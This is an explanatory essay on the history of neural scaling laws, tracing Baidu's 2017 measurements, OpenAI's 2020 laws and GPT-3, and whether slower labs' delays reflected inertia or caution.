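# How quickly AI labs acted on neural scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

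## What a scaling law predicts and what would count as a slow response

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a neural network's performance from its size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. In 2017 researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published measurements of these relationships across several fields, and in January 2020 OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory behind the GPT models, published laws for language models. By May 2020 OpenAI had also trained and described GPT-3, a language model ten times the size of any earlier one of its type. In 2022 *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, showed that GPT-3 and its successors had been trained on far too little data for their size. Anyone could read these results when they appeared, but some laboratories acted on them within months while others took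 years. Observers still disagree about whether the slower ones were failing to act or being sensibly careful.

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured on text held out of training. Lower is better: a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right token, and a loss of 1 to about 37 percent. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and C, the training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations).

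Almost all the language models at issue are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced at Google in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Many earlier language networks processed text one token at a time. A transformer relates the tokens of a passage to each other through a mechanism called attention and can process them in parallel during training, which makes it faster to train on many chips.

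A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only some. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), a router sends each token through one of many parallel blocks, so engineers can add parameters by adding blocks while the computation per token stays the same. A sparse model with a trillion parameters can therefore take less computation to train than a dense one with a few hundred billion.

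### What the curve promises

Under a power law, loss falls as a fixed power of some input X. If the exponent is −0.1, doubling X lowers the loss by about 7 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10 = 1,024 times as much X, and halving it again takes another factor of 1,024.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, OpenAI, January 2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its parameter count, with an exponent of about −0.076, provided that data and training time are not in short supply. Each doubling of the parameter count therefore cuts the loss by about 5 percent, and halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the loss as falling by a few percent with each doubling of model or dataset size.

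The gains are steady, but each one requires more resources than the last, so observers could take the same small improvement as a reason to continue or to stop. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, quotes critics who had compared two recent record-holding models, one about twice the size of the other. The larger model had gained only 1.5 percent on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and the critics concluded that growth by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". But a small exponent would lead one to expect roughly this kind of small gain per doubling, although the law describes loss and LAMBADA scores measure accuracy.

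A scaling law also leaves open how far its curve extends, which matters to anyone paying for a training run. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted their law to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and saw no flattening at the largest sizes, but they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) had described a final region in which only irreducible error remains, which no amount of data can remove. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than the largest model behind the 2020 fit, so the fit could not guarantee that the trend would hold at that size.

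The law also doesn't predict whether a model with lower loss, which is better at predicting text, will be able to translate, do arithmetic or earn money. Because loss had fallen smoothly with scale, Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability to learn a task from a few examples would grow too, and they trained the large model partly to test this hypothesis. A lab could therefore accept every number in the scaling papers and still reasonably doubt that the product would justify the expense.

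### The size of a run

Training compute follows from N and D by a short piece of arithmetic. To make a prediction, a dense transformer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which adds four. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

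GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 because they start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A computer that sustained a million billion operations per second would take about ten years to complete the training.

The formula is an approximation that ignores the attention operation, which Brown and colleagues put at usually less than 10 percent of the total compute. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but on less than half of its filtered web pages. For a sparse model, N must count only the parameters used on each token, or the estimate will be far too high.

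With those provisos, the rule holds up well and agrees with regulators' figures. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives. That model has about a fiftieth of GPT-3's parameters but took about a quarter of its compute, so parameter counts alone are a poor guide to how much compute a laboratory committed.

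### From a published result to a trained model

Before a paper leads to a model at another laboratory, people with influence there have to believe the result, and someone has to fund a training run. Engineers have to build the dataset, the cluster of chips, and the software that splits a model too large for one chip across many. Then the model has to train, and the laboratory has to decide whether and when to announce it. Any of these steps can be delayed, and a delay in believing the result needs a different explanation from a delay in getting chips.

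A lab that makes a discovery can act on it before publishing, so response times should be counted from publication only for other labs. All ten researchers who wrote the OpenAI scaling paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting early on that a giant language model would keep improving. The four months between the two papers therefore don't show how fast an outside lab could have moved.

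A lab's response time can be measured to the end of training or to the announcement. The end of training is the better date for judging how quickly the lab came to believe in scaling and funded and built a model, because the announcement date also includes any time the lab chose to wait before going public. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates the end of training for DeepMind's Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind published its account of Gopher only later.

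Training runs were also growing before anyone had a scaling law for language models. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that a separate trend of very large models, trained by large corporations, began in late 2015, with training compute doubling about every ten months. A large model from 2021 might therefore have continued that trend and been little influenced by any paper.

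Researchers disagree about whether growth in training compute continued in the years after the Baidu study. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Lyzhov (2021) that found it stalled after 2018, with GPT-3 using only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. They attribute his result to a small sample and to his fitting one trend where they see two.

If the factor of 1.5 is right, DeepMind had close to the raw computing power GPT-3 needed in 2017, more than two years before GPT-3. That supports the case for inertia, but only to a degree, because OpenAI also had to filter hundreds of billions of tokens of text and divide the model among many processors to fit it in memory. DeepMind's Go program learned by playing against itself, without any text, and its network was small by comparison, so DeepMind would still have had to build the means to do both.

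### Telling inertia from caution

The reason for a delay matters to a wider argument about AI progress. The researcher Paul Christiano argues that profit-seeking companies quickly use up easy improvements, so there should be little "overhang", meaning capability that labs could build with existing means but have not. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a company that forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump when someone remembered, but a company that cared about money would not have forgotten. Large gains left unused for years through inertia would therefore count against Christiano's view much more than gains that labs postponed for good reasons.

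On the inertia reading, laboratories had the evidence and the means but either made no decision or were held back by habit and internal structure. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post written after GPT-3 appeared, estimates that the model cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development at the time, so their budgets could easily have covered a similar model. In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern Branwen blamed disbelief, saying that Google Brain and DeepMind did not share OpenAI's faith in the scaling hypothesis. This is the claim that enlarging existing kinds of network, with more data and compute, is enough to produce much more general abilities.

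If the labs were being cautious, they weighed the costs and the doubts, ran smaller trials first, and spent more as the doubts shrank. Large runs do warrant care, because mistakes are expensive to fix. A bug in OpenAI's data filtering left some test material in GPT-3's training set, and the company judged that it could not afford to retrain the model.

The length of a delay doesn't show whether caution or inertia caused it, because a two-year wait leaves the same gap in the record whether or not there were good reasons for it. The useful evidence is what people did in the meantime. The records of a cautious laboratory should show cost estimates, doubts stated at the time, a series of runs of increasing size, and budgets that changed when results came in. In a laboratory held back by inertia, it is more likely that researchers accepted the result but nobody had the job of acting on it, or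 that computers stayed with established projects out of habit.

Trials deserve particular weight because they required little compute. By the figures in the GPT-3 paper, the seven smaller models that OpenAI trained for comparison, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, together took about a seventh of the largest model's compute, and the one with 1.3 billion parameters took less than 1 percent. Such runs could show whether the curve appeared with a laboratory's own data and code, though not whether it bends at larger scales. A laboratory that doubted the curve and never ran even small trials looks inert, regardless of the reasons it gave later.

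Some evidence is consistent with either caution or inertia. A researcher may doubt scaling, as Branwen described, because of an argument or because their group does not build ever larger models. That doubt can fairly be called caution if it had grounds at the time and gave way when the evidence changed. A surge of spending after GPT-3 is also ambiguous. The GPT-3 results provided answers to questions about what lower loss was good for, so a careful laboratory would have spent more after seeing them, but an inert one might have done the same because a rival had embarrassed it. Knowing whether the laboratory had tried to answer those questions itself helps distinguish the two.

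Hindsight makes this harder to judge. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that many people had expected an increase in scale as large as GPT-3's to bring diminishing or even negative returns, and that the result surprised most people, including Branwen. Half a year later, according to Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, researchers were hurrying to say they had predicted it all along. Statements written before May 2020 are therefore much better evidence of what a laboratory could have known than the same people's later recollections.

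The public record also probably makes the case for inertia look stronger than it is, because labs publish the training runs they make and seldom the ones they consider and reject. From outside, a careful decision to wait can look the same as no decision, so missing documents are weak evidence that a lab gave the question no thought. Stronger evidence of inertia would have to come from people who worked at the labs, or from signs that a lab had accepted the scaling result and lacked only the will to use it.

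## What Baidu measured in 2017 and what labs did with it before 2020

Researchers had long known that learning systems improve with more data, but they could not reliably say by how much. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, and accuracy kept rising as the training text grew toward a billion words. In 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google found that image recognition also kept improving with up to 300 million pictures, and they described the gain as logarithmic. When Hestness and colleagues reviewed this work for their December 2017 study, they thought Banko and Brill's results looked like a power law and called Sun's conclusion curious. Nobody had yet shown whether power laws held across deep learning.

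Most theoretical work predicted that error would fall in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times as much data halves the error, so improving accuracy would have required relatively little extra data. The Baidu team set out to measure the real exponents so that a company could estimate, before paying for data and computing power, how much of each a given accuracy would require.

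### Fitting a model to every amount of data

For each task, the team took a large training set and a network design that had recently set records. They shuffled the set and drew samples of increasing size from it, starting at around 0.1 percent of the data and roughly doubling each time. Shuffling gave the small samples much the same mix of material as the large ones. They scored every model on a validation set that shared no examples with any of the samples.

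The Baidu researchers then looked for the model size that did best on each sample. On the smallest sample, they tried many combinations of depth and width. For each larger sample, they enlarged the best model from the previous one, usually in proportion to the data or by somewhat less, and searched again around that size, often adjusting the training settings too. They also switched off techniques such as weight decay, which can limit how much a model can learn. Finally, they plotted the lowest error for each sample against the sample's size on a log-log plot, where a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

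The search over sizes matters because a model of fixed size eventually stops improving. In German-to-English translation, the team first fixed the model at 17 million or 48 million parameters. Error fell steeply, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, then leveled off as the models ran out of capacity. When the model could grow with the data, error fell more slowly, with an exponent of −0.128, but kept falling for longer. In speech recognition, a model with 1.7 million parameters likewise stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

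The team found straight lines in every field it tested, but their slopes differed greatly. The last column below is calculated from the exponents in the same way as before.

| Task | What counts as error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
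| Predicting the next character | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the slope depends on the error measure. For images, the exponent was −0.309 when the model's first guess had to be right and −0.488 when the right answer only had to be among its top five. Still, language models would improve slowly with more data whichever measure is used. Hestness and colleagues concluded that they would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate.

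Changing the network's design shifted the line up or down but barely changed its slope. For word prediction, the team compared two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time and carry forward a memory of earlier words. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the recurrent highway network organize that memory quite differently, yet both gave exponents close to −0.066. Increasing the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5 percent less accurate but did not change the slope. In character prediction, a different training algorithm shifted the curve by about 5 percent.

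This result was directly relevant to how a lab should divide its money between inventing new designs and making existing ones bigger. With a slope of −0.066, a new design that lowers the loss by 5 percent helps slightly more than doubling the training text. Hestness and colleagues wrote that the search for better designs depended on "unreliable epiphany" and presented increasing data and computing as the lower-risk complement. Their evidence for a fixed slope was limited, though. It came from a handful of designs, and they wrote only that they had not yet found anything that changed it.

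The size of the best-fitting model also grew predictably with the amount of data. For word models, it grew as roughly the 0.7 power of the amount of text, so with ten times as much text, the best model was about five times larger. For images, the power was 0.57. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues would later favor very large models and relatively modest amounts of data.

A reader could combine the two exponents to estimate how much compute a lower loss would require. By the 6ND rule, if parameters grow as the 0.7 power of the data, compute grows as the 1.7 power. Ten times the text then takes about 50 times the compute and lowers the loss by 14 percent. The implied exponent for compute is −0.066 divided by 1.7, or about −0.04, so each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than 3 percent. The paper therefore implied that language models would improve predictably, but only with large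 increases in compute.

The experiments used roughly 50 years of processing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most labs use to train networks. Hardware still limited the study, since the largest models often ran out of memory and the longest runs took six weeks. The word models used at most 40 percent of the Billion Word Dataset, a standard collection of text, and beyond about 10 percent they began to do worse than the line predicted. The Baidu team treated this as a sign of poor tuning, though it could also have been read as the start of a plateau. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap.

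Hestness and colleagues gave mostly practical advice. They suggested that engineers compare designs on small datasets and scale up the best ones, treat a departure from the line as a hint that something was broken, and use the line to plan hardware purchases. They did not suggest that a large enough language model might learn to translate or answer questions by itself. They described language models as important components of speech recognition and translation systems, and someone who thought of them that way had little reason to take on the largest expense in the table.

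### The bill for near-human word prediction

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), three members of the Baidu team, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, estimated the resources needed to reach a target accuracy on each task. They based the targets on expert opinion and earlier estimates of the best achievable accuracy, then extended the scaling curves to those targets.

For word models, the best existing loss was 3.37 nats per word (a nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms). That corresponds to a typical probability of 3.4 percent for the right word. The target was 2.48 nats, or 8.4 percent, which is near the limit that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated for the predictability of English in 1951. The fitted curve was

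loss = 13.0 × m^(−0.066)

where m is the number of words in the training set. With the existing 768 million words it gives 3.37. Multiplying m by 100 multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.066), or 0.74, and brings it to about 2.49. The model must grow as well, by 100^0.68, or about 23 times. The result is a network of 23.8 billion parameters and a dataset of 77 billion words. Loss would fall by about a quarter in exchange for some 2,300 times the computation. Halving it might not be possible at any price, because that would take it far below Shannon's estimate.

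The projection also depended on the line staying straight well beyond the data it was based on. The target dataset was about 250 times larger than the biggest sample the team had used to train word models in 2017.

On a single accelerator similar to Nvidia's V100, a leading chip of the time, one pass through the 77 billion words would take about 84 years. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos then showed on paper how to finish in a week:

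- They slimmed the last hidden layer with an existing technique and adopted a larger vocabulary, which together cut the time nearly twelvefold, to 2,707 days. A more realistic allowance for traffic between chip and memory raised it again, to 4,671 days.
- Sharing each batch of text among 1,024 accelerators would reduce that to 6.2 days. But every accelerator would have to hold about 126 gigabytes, and the chip they had in mind held 32.
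- They therefore planned for 512 copies of the model and spread the four layers of each copy over four accelerators, which made 2,048 accelerators and 7.2 days. The table of word representations was still too big for one chip, so they split it into three pieces.

By the end of this process the chips would do useful arithmetic at only 14.5 percent of their peak speed. The three researchers also assumed batches of more than 65,000 text samples, twice the largest they could cite from earlier work.

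All this comes to about 40 accelerator-years for one attempt at the far end of the curve, slightly less than the 50 GPU-years Baidu had already used to measure the curve in its 2017 study, although the older chips were probably slower. It is therefore hard to argue that the amount of computation alone put the run out of reach. It would have been harder to get 2,048 fast chips at the same time with fast links between them, write software that could split the model, and collect a hundred times more text. A real project would also have needed money for failed attempts, which this estimate leaves out.

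GPT-3, which OpenAI described a little over a year later, had about seven times as many parameters as the projected word model. It trained on about four times as many units of text, although its units were tokens, which are often shorter than words. By the 6ND rule, the word model needed 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute. The paper's timings for the 84-year version imply roughly three times the 6ND figure for the word model. The projected model that predicts one character at a time was closer to GPT-3 in size, at 146 billion parameters, and a single pass would have taken about 9,600 years on one accelerator. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos expected models to reach hundreds of billions of parameters, and noted that Google researchers had said they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. So people who followed this literature in 2019 had no reason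 to find a model of GPT-3's size unthinkable.

The same paper, however, also contained good reasons to leave language until last. Cutting the character error rate in speech recognition from 9.5 to 4 percent was projected to take 33 times more data and a model 6.6 times larger. One pass through that data would take about three months on a single accelerator, or less than a day on about a hundred. The figures for images were similar. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos judged these goals to be within reach of existing methods, but wrote that language would require significant innovation in how to divide the work among chips. A company with a speech product and a limited budget would have been sensible to buy more speech data.

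Readers also had to decide whether the language curves applied to transformers, since the curves all came from recurrent networks. The fixed slope was a reason to think they did, because if a new design only shifts the line, a transformer should follow a parallel line from a better starting point. But the team had tested no transformer language models, and a few recurrent designs are limited evidence for a claim about all designs. Kaplan and colleagues did not publish a comparison of LSTMs with transformers until January 2020.

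The conclusions about hardware were less transferable. Recurrent networks make poor use of chips built for arithmetic because they repeatedly wait for data from memory, and Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos urged chipmakers to provide larger memories and caches for them. The transformer, by then two years old, eases that problem by processing data in parallel. A reader who knew the design could reasonably have discounted some of the paper's pessimistic conclusions, but tens of billions of parameters would still have to fit into memory.

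Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues extended the forecasting in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). The Baidu team had fitted separate curves for data and model size. Rosenfeld's group fitted a single formula relating error to both, with a power-law term for each and a constant for the error that remains. They fitted it to small models and datasets, then predicted the error of larger ones on image and language tasks. This was close to what a lab would need to budget for a large run, but the group used academic datasets, which were far smaller than the text collections used to train that year's big language models.

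### What Baidu did next, and who was first

The study came from Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab. In August 2017, the startup investor Y Combinator interviewed the lab's director, Adam Coates, and introduced the lab's goal as technology that would affect at least 100 million people (Y Combinator, 2017). Much of the interview was about turning speech into text and text into speech. For a lab with that goal, the curves were mainly a tool for improving products, and the speech curve was one of the steepest.

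The group had also been through internal conflict. According to a Big Technology profile, Baidu had given the researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to build an AI team, but people left over turf battles about its increasingly valuable work, and then over interference from powerful figures in China, until the lab fell apart. The profile places this collapse before OpenAI was founded in late 2015. But the lab had a director giving interviews in August 2017, and Baidu researchers published both scaling papers after that, so the decline must have been slower or less complete than the profile suggests. The decline may have made a large training run harder to organize, but it can't be the whole reason that none followed.

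A lack of conviction doesn't seem to be the reason either, at least among the researchers. Greg Diamos, a co-author of both papers, told Big Technology that the discovery was the most significant he had seen in his life. If the reason was inertia, one would expect this pattern of people who believed the result and an organization that did not act on it. But Diamos was speaking years after events had proved him right, and there is no public record that anyone at Baidu proposed a large language model in 2018 and was refused. The company's researchers did publish the 2019 projection, along with free software for estimating a network's computing needs.

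Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Baidu had already trained large language models by then, and a product launch depends on much besides belief in scaling, so the gap of more than five years between the first paper and the chatbot would be a misleading measure of how quickly Baidu acted on scaling laws.

Dario Amodei, who later led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, joined Baidu in November 2014 and saw the pattern before anyone at the lab wrote it down as a law. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls making the team's recurrent speech networks larger, giving them more data and training them for longer, and seeing them improve each time. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he says. At first he thought the effect might be specific to speech.

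Dario Amodei's accounts of when he became convinced about language are not quite consistent. He told Fridman that it happened in 2017, when he saw the results of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, when GPT-1 had just come out. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so he was either remembering early internal results or misremembering the year. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he said the model that persuaded him was GPT-2, from 2019. These inconsistencies don't make his central story implausible, but they mean his recollections can't reliably date his beliefs to within a year.

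The Fridman interview in November 2024 revived an argument about whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI (Sensi Tech Hub, *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI*). Amodei noticed a tendency in 2014, but without exponents or forecasts. Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that he and his colleagues published in 2016, is better evidence. Hestness and colleagues cite it as showing power-law gains from more data with a model of fixed size. The 2017 study then established the law for data across several fields, along with the predictable growth of model size. Baidu was clearly first on those points. OpenAI's contribution in 2020 was to measure transformers and to treat compute as a budget that a lab must divide between model size and data. Weng (2026) follows this order in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, starting with early work on the predictability of loss before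 turning to Kaplan and colleagues.

The length of the delay depends on which result gets the credit. If the decisive result dates from January 2020, the slower labs took a year or two to respond, but if it dates from December 2017, the whole field, including OpenAI, took more than two years to train a model of GPT-3's size. The later date seems fairer for judging a decision to build a giant transformer, since Baidu's curves did not show how transformers would scale. The earlier date is fair for judging a smaller step, because from then on any well-funded lab had a published method for drawing such a curve with its own networks and could have tried it on a modest scale.

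### From GPT-1 to Turing-NLG

While Baidu's researchers were making projections, other labs were training larger models. The record model size rose from 117 million to 17 billion parameters in 20 months, doubling about every three months.

| Model | Lab | Published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
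| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |

GPT-1 and BERT made improvements in language modeling more useful. Their developers trained a transformer on a large amount of ordinary text, which needed no human labels, and then adapted it with a little further training to tasks such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model that predicted text better now did better on many of these tasks too. The slope for language was presumably no steeper than before, but by the end of 2018 a lab that had sensibly ignored the bottom row of Baidu's table in 2017 had a reason to look at it again.

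OpenAI's researchers knew of the Baidu study by 2019, a year before OpenAI published scaling laws of its own. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the GPT-2 paper, cites Hestness and colleagues for a thorough analysis of how performance depends on model size and data. The OpenAI researchers trained four sizes of model and plotted the scores on reading comprehension, translation and other tasks against the number of parameters. They wrote that their results were much noisier than Baidu's but suggested that similar trends continued beyond a billion parameters. The citation is part of a review of related work and doesn't prove that the Baidu study influenced the decision to train GPT-2.

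Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, two of the nine researchers who wrote the 2017 study, moved to Google and co-wrote the T5 paper. It cites their earlier work among the evidence that a larger model with a larger dataset often performs better. They were on the team that trained Google's largest dense language model of 2019, so if Google was slow to go further, it was not because it didn't know about the Baidu findings.

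Nvidia and Microsoft worked on the engineering of larger models. Nvidia's researchers trained Megatron-LM on 512 GPUs by dividing the arithmetic within each layer among several chips. This addressed much the same memory problem that Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos had described earlier that year. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on February 10, 2020, and BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020) reproduced a chart comparing its training progress with that of the 8-billion-parameter Megatron. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* reported that the model beat the best existing results on many language tasks. On the same day, according to VentureBeat, Microsoft released DeepSpeed, a free software library that makes it easier to train large models on many chips. T5 was larger than Megatron, although VentureBeat ranked Megatron as the second-largest transformer.

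Nvidia and Microsoft both had commercial reasons to train a record-breaking model, whether or not they expected much from the model itself. Nvidia sells the chips, and Turing-NLG was a good advertisement for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training software. Their models are therefore weaker evidence of belief in scaling than their size suggests. But after these models, other labs could no longer claim that training at this scale was impractical. Turing-NLG had about 70 percent of the parameters that the Baidu researchers had projected for near-human word prediction, and it arrived about a year after they published the projection. By February 2020 at least four companies had trained a model with more than a billion parameters.

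The growth in model size during this period looks more like caution than neglect. Each record model was between 1.3 and 5.5 times the size of the one before, so no lab had to risk much on an untested size. But the labs mostly compared their models after training, and did not publish curves forecasting how good the next one would be. A manager who had to approve a model ten times larger than Turing-NLG could point to a run of successes. But until OpenAI's paper appeared in January 2020, there was little published to base a numerical forecast on beyond Baidu's curves for recurrent networks and the small-scale fits of Rosenfeld's group.

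## The 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3: what they settled and what they left in doubt

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published scaling curves for transformers that included compute as a variable and provided a basis for forecasting. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. These parameter counts exclude the tables that represent each token and its position, because the trend was cleaner without them. A typical run consisted of 250,000 updates, each using about half a million tokens, for a total of nearly six passes through the full dataset.

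The team limited one resource at a time to measure its effect on the loss. For size, they trained models of many sizes until the models had nearly stopped improving. For data, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text, ending each run when the test loss stopped falling. For compute, they found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget. All three sets of results fell close to straight lines on a log-log plot.

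| Scarce resource | Exponent | Twice as much lowers the loss by | Ten times as much lowers it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Data | −0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | −0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The compute row matters most to anyone paying for a training run. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. The exponent of −0.05 is slightly better than the roughly −0.04 that Baidu's word models implied, but improvement is still very slow.

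The evidence was weakest for the data law, which covered only a little over two orders of magnitude, compared with six for the parameter law and eight for the compute law. Kaplan and colleagues' combined formula for model size and data also fitted poorly for the smallest datasets. The laws had no accepted explanation, and the team wrote that without a theory it was hard to tell when to trust the laws. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question.

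The results suggested that a network's size matters more than the details of its design. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design when both had about the same number of parameters. The team also found that LSTMs like Baidu's did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. A lab relying on Baidu's curves would therefore have underestimated what a transformer could do with a long text.

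### Where to spend extra compute

Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. In their fits, the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the amount of data as the 0.27 power. By these fits, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times as many tokens.

The advice follows from a formula for the loss during training:

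loss = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. Making ten times as many updates cuts the second term by 83 percent, so it soon becomes much smaller than the first term, which only a larger model can reduce. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when the second term is about a tenth of the first, which means training stops while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Researchers more often trained to within about 2 percent of that level. By the team's estimate, a lab that used a model 2.7 times larger and stopped early would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

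The data exponent applies when a lab is short of text but can train for as long as it likes, whereas the advice is for a lab that has plenty of text but is short of compute. The advice therefore doesn't contradict the exponents, though *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that it seems to at first, because the data exponent is steeper than the parameter exponent.

The number of updates hardly grows under this plan, because the lab can process the extra tokens in larger batches split across more chips. So a lab with enough chips could train a much larger model without waiting much longer. The one warning in the literature came from the Baidu researchers, who had found that data should grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their own result was the opposite. DeepMind's 2022 study showed that large models trained according to OpenAI's advice had too little data.

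### Where the laws contradict each other

The advice also led to a contradiction, which Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. Under the compute law, the loss falls as the −0.05 power of compute. But a lab that follows the advice adds data slowly, and under the data law, the lowest loss it can reach with that much text falls only as about the −0.03 power of compute. If both trends continued, the forecast loss would eventually drop below this minimum, which is impossible, so at least one of the laws must fail by then.

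They estimated that the lines cross near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have learned all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be roughly the lowest loss any model could reach.

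GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. That is within a factor of three of the compute estimated for the crossing, though GPT-3 had only about a sixth of the estimated parameters. Given the margin of error, the laws could have failed at 1,000 petaflop/s-days, well short of GPT-3. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but they were comparing it with their own models, the largest of which had used perhaps a few hundredths to a few tenths of a percent of the compute at the crossing. Anyone planning a run of GPT-3's size had to allow that the loss might stop improving before reaching that scale.

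### Three doubts for whoever holds the budget

Before paying for a giant model, a manager still had reason to doubt that the scaling curve would continue to that size, that a lower loss would produce useful abilities, and that those abilities would earn revenue.

Kaplan and colleagues gave evidence about whether the curve continues, though only for much smaller models. They also showed that the models' loss on books and Wikipedia improved in parallel with their loss on the Reddit-linked pages, so the trend was not limited to one collection. They wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether a lower loss leads to better results on language tasks, and suggested that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They gave no evidence about revenue.

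### Whether the curve continues

GPT-3 was a fairly clean test of the curve because OpenAI changed little besides the scale. Brown and colleagues kept most of GPT-2's design, but in alternate layers they used a form of attention that takes less computation. They also gave the model a context window of 2,048 tokens, twice the length used for the scaling laws. The largest of their eight models had 96 layers. They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, down to 570 gigabytes, then added books, Wikipedia and the Reddit-linked pages.

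"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, cited the scaling laws as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. But for GPT-3's compute, the scaling-law formula gives a model of about 500 billion parameters, nearly three times GPT-3's size.

The loss followed the forecast closely. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found at most a slight bend away from the power law. A fit to the GPT-3 models gave a compute exponent of −0.048, compared with −0.050 in January, so ten times the compute would lower the loss by 10.5 percent instead of 11.

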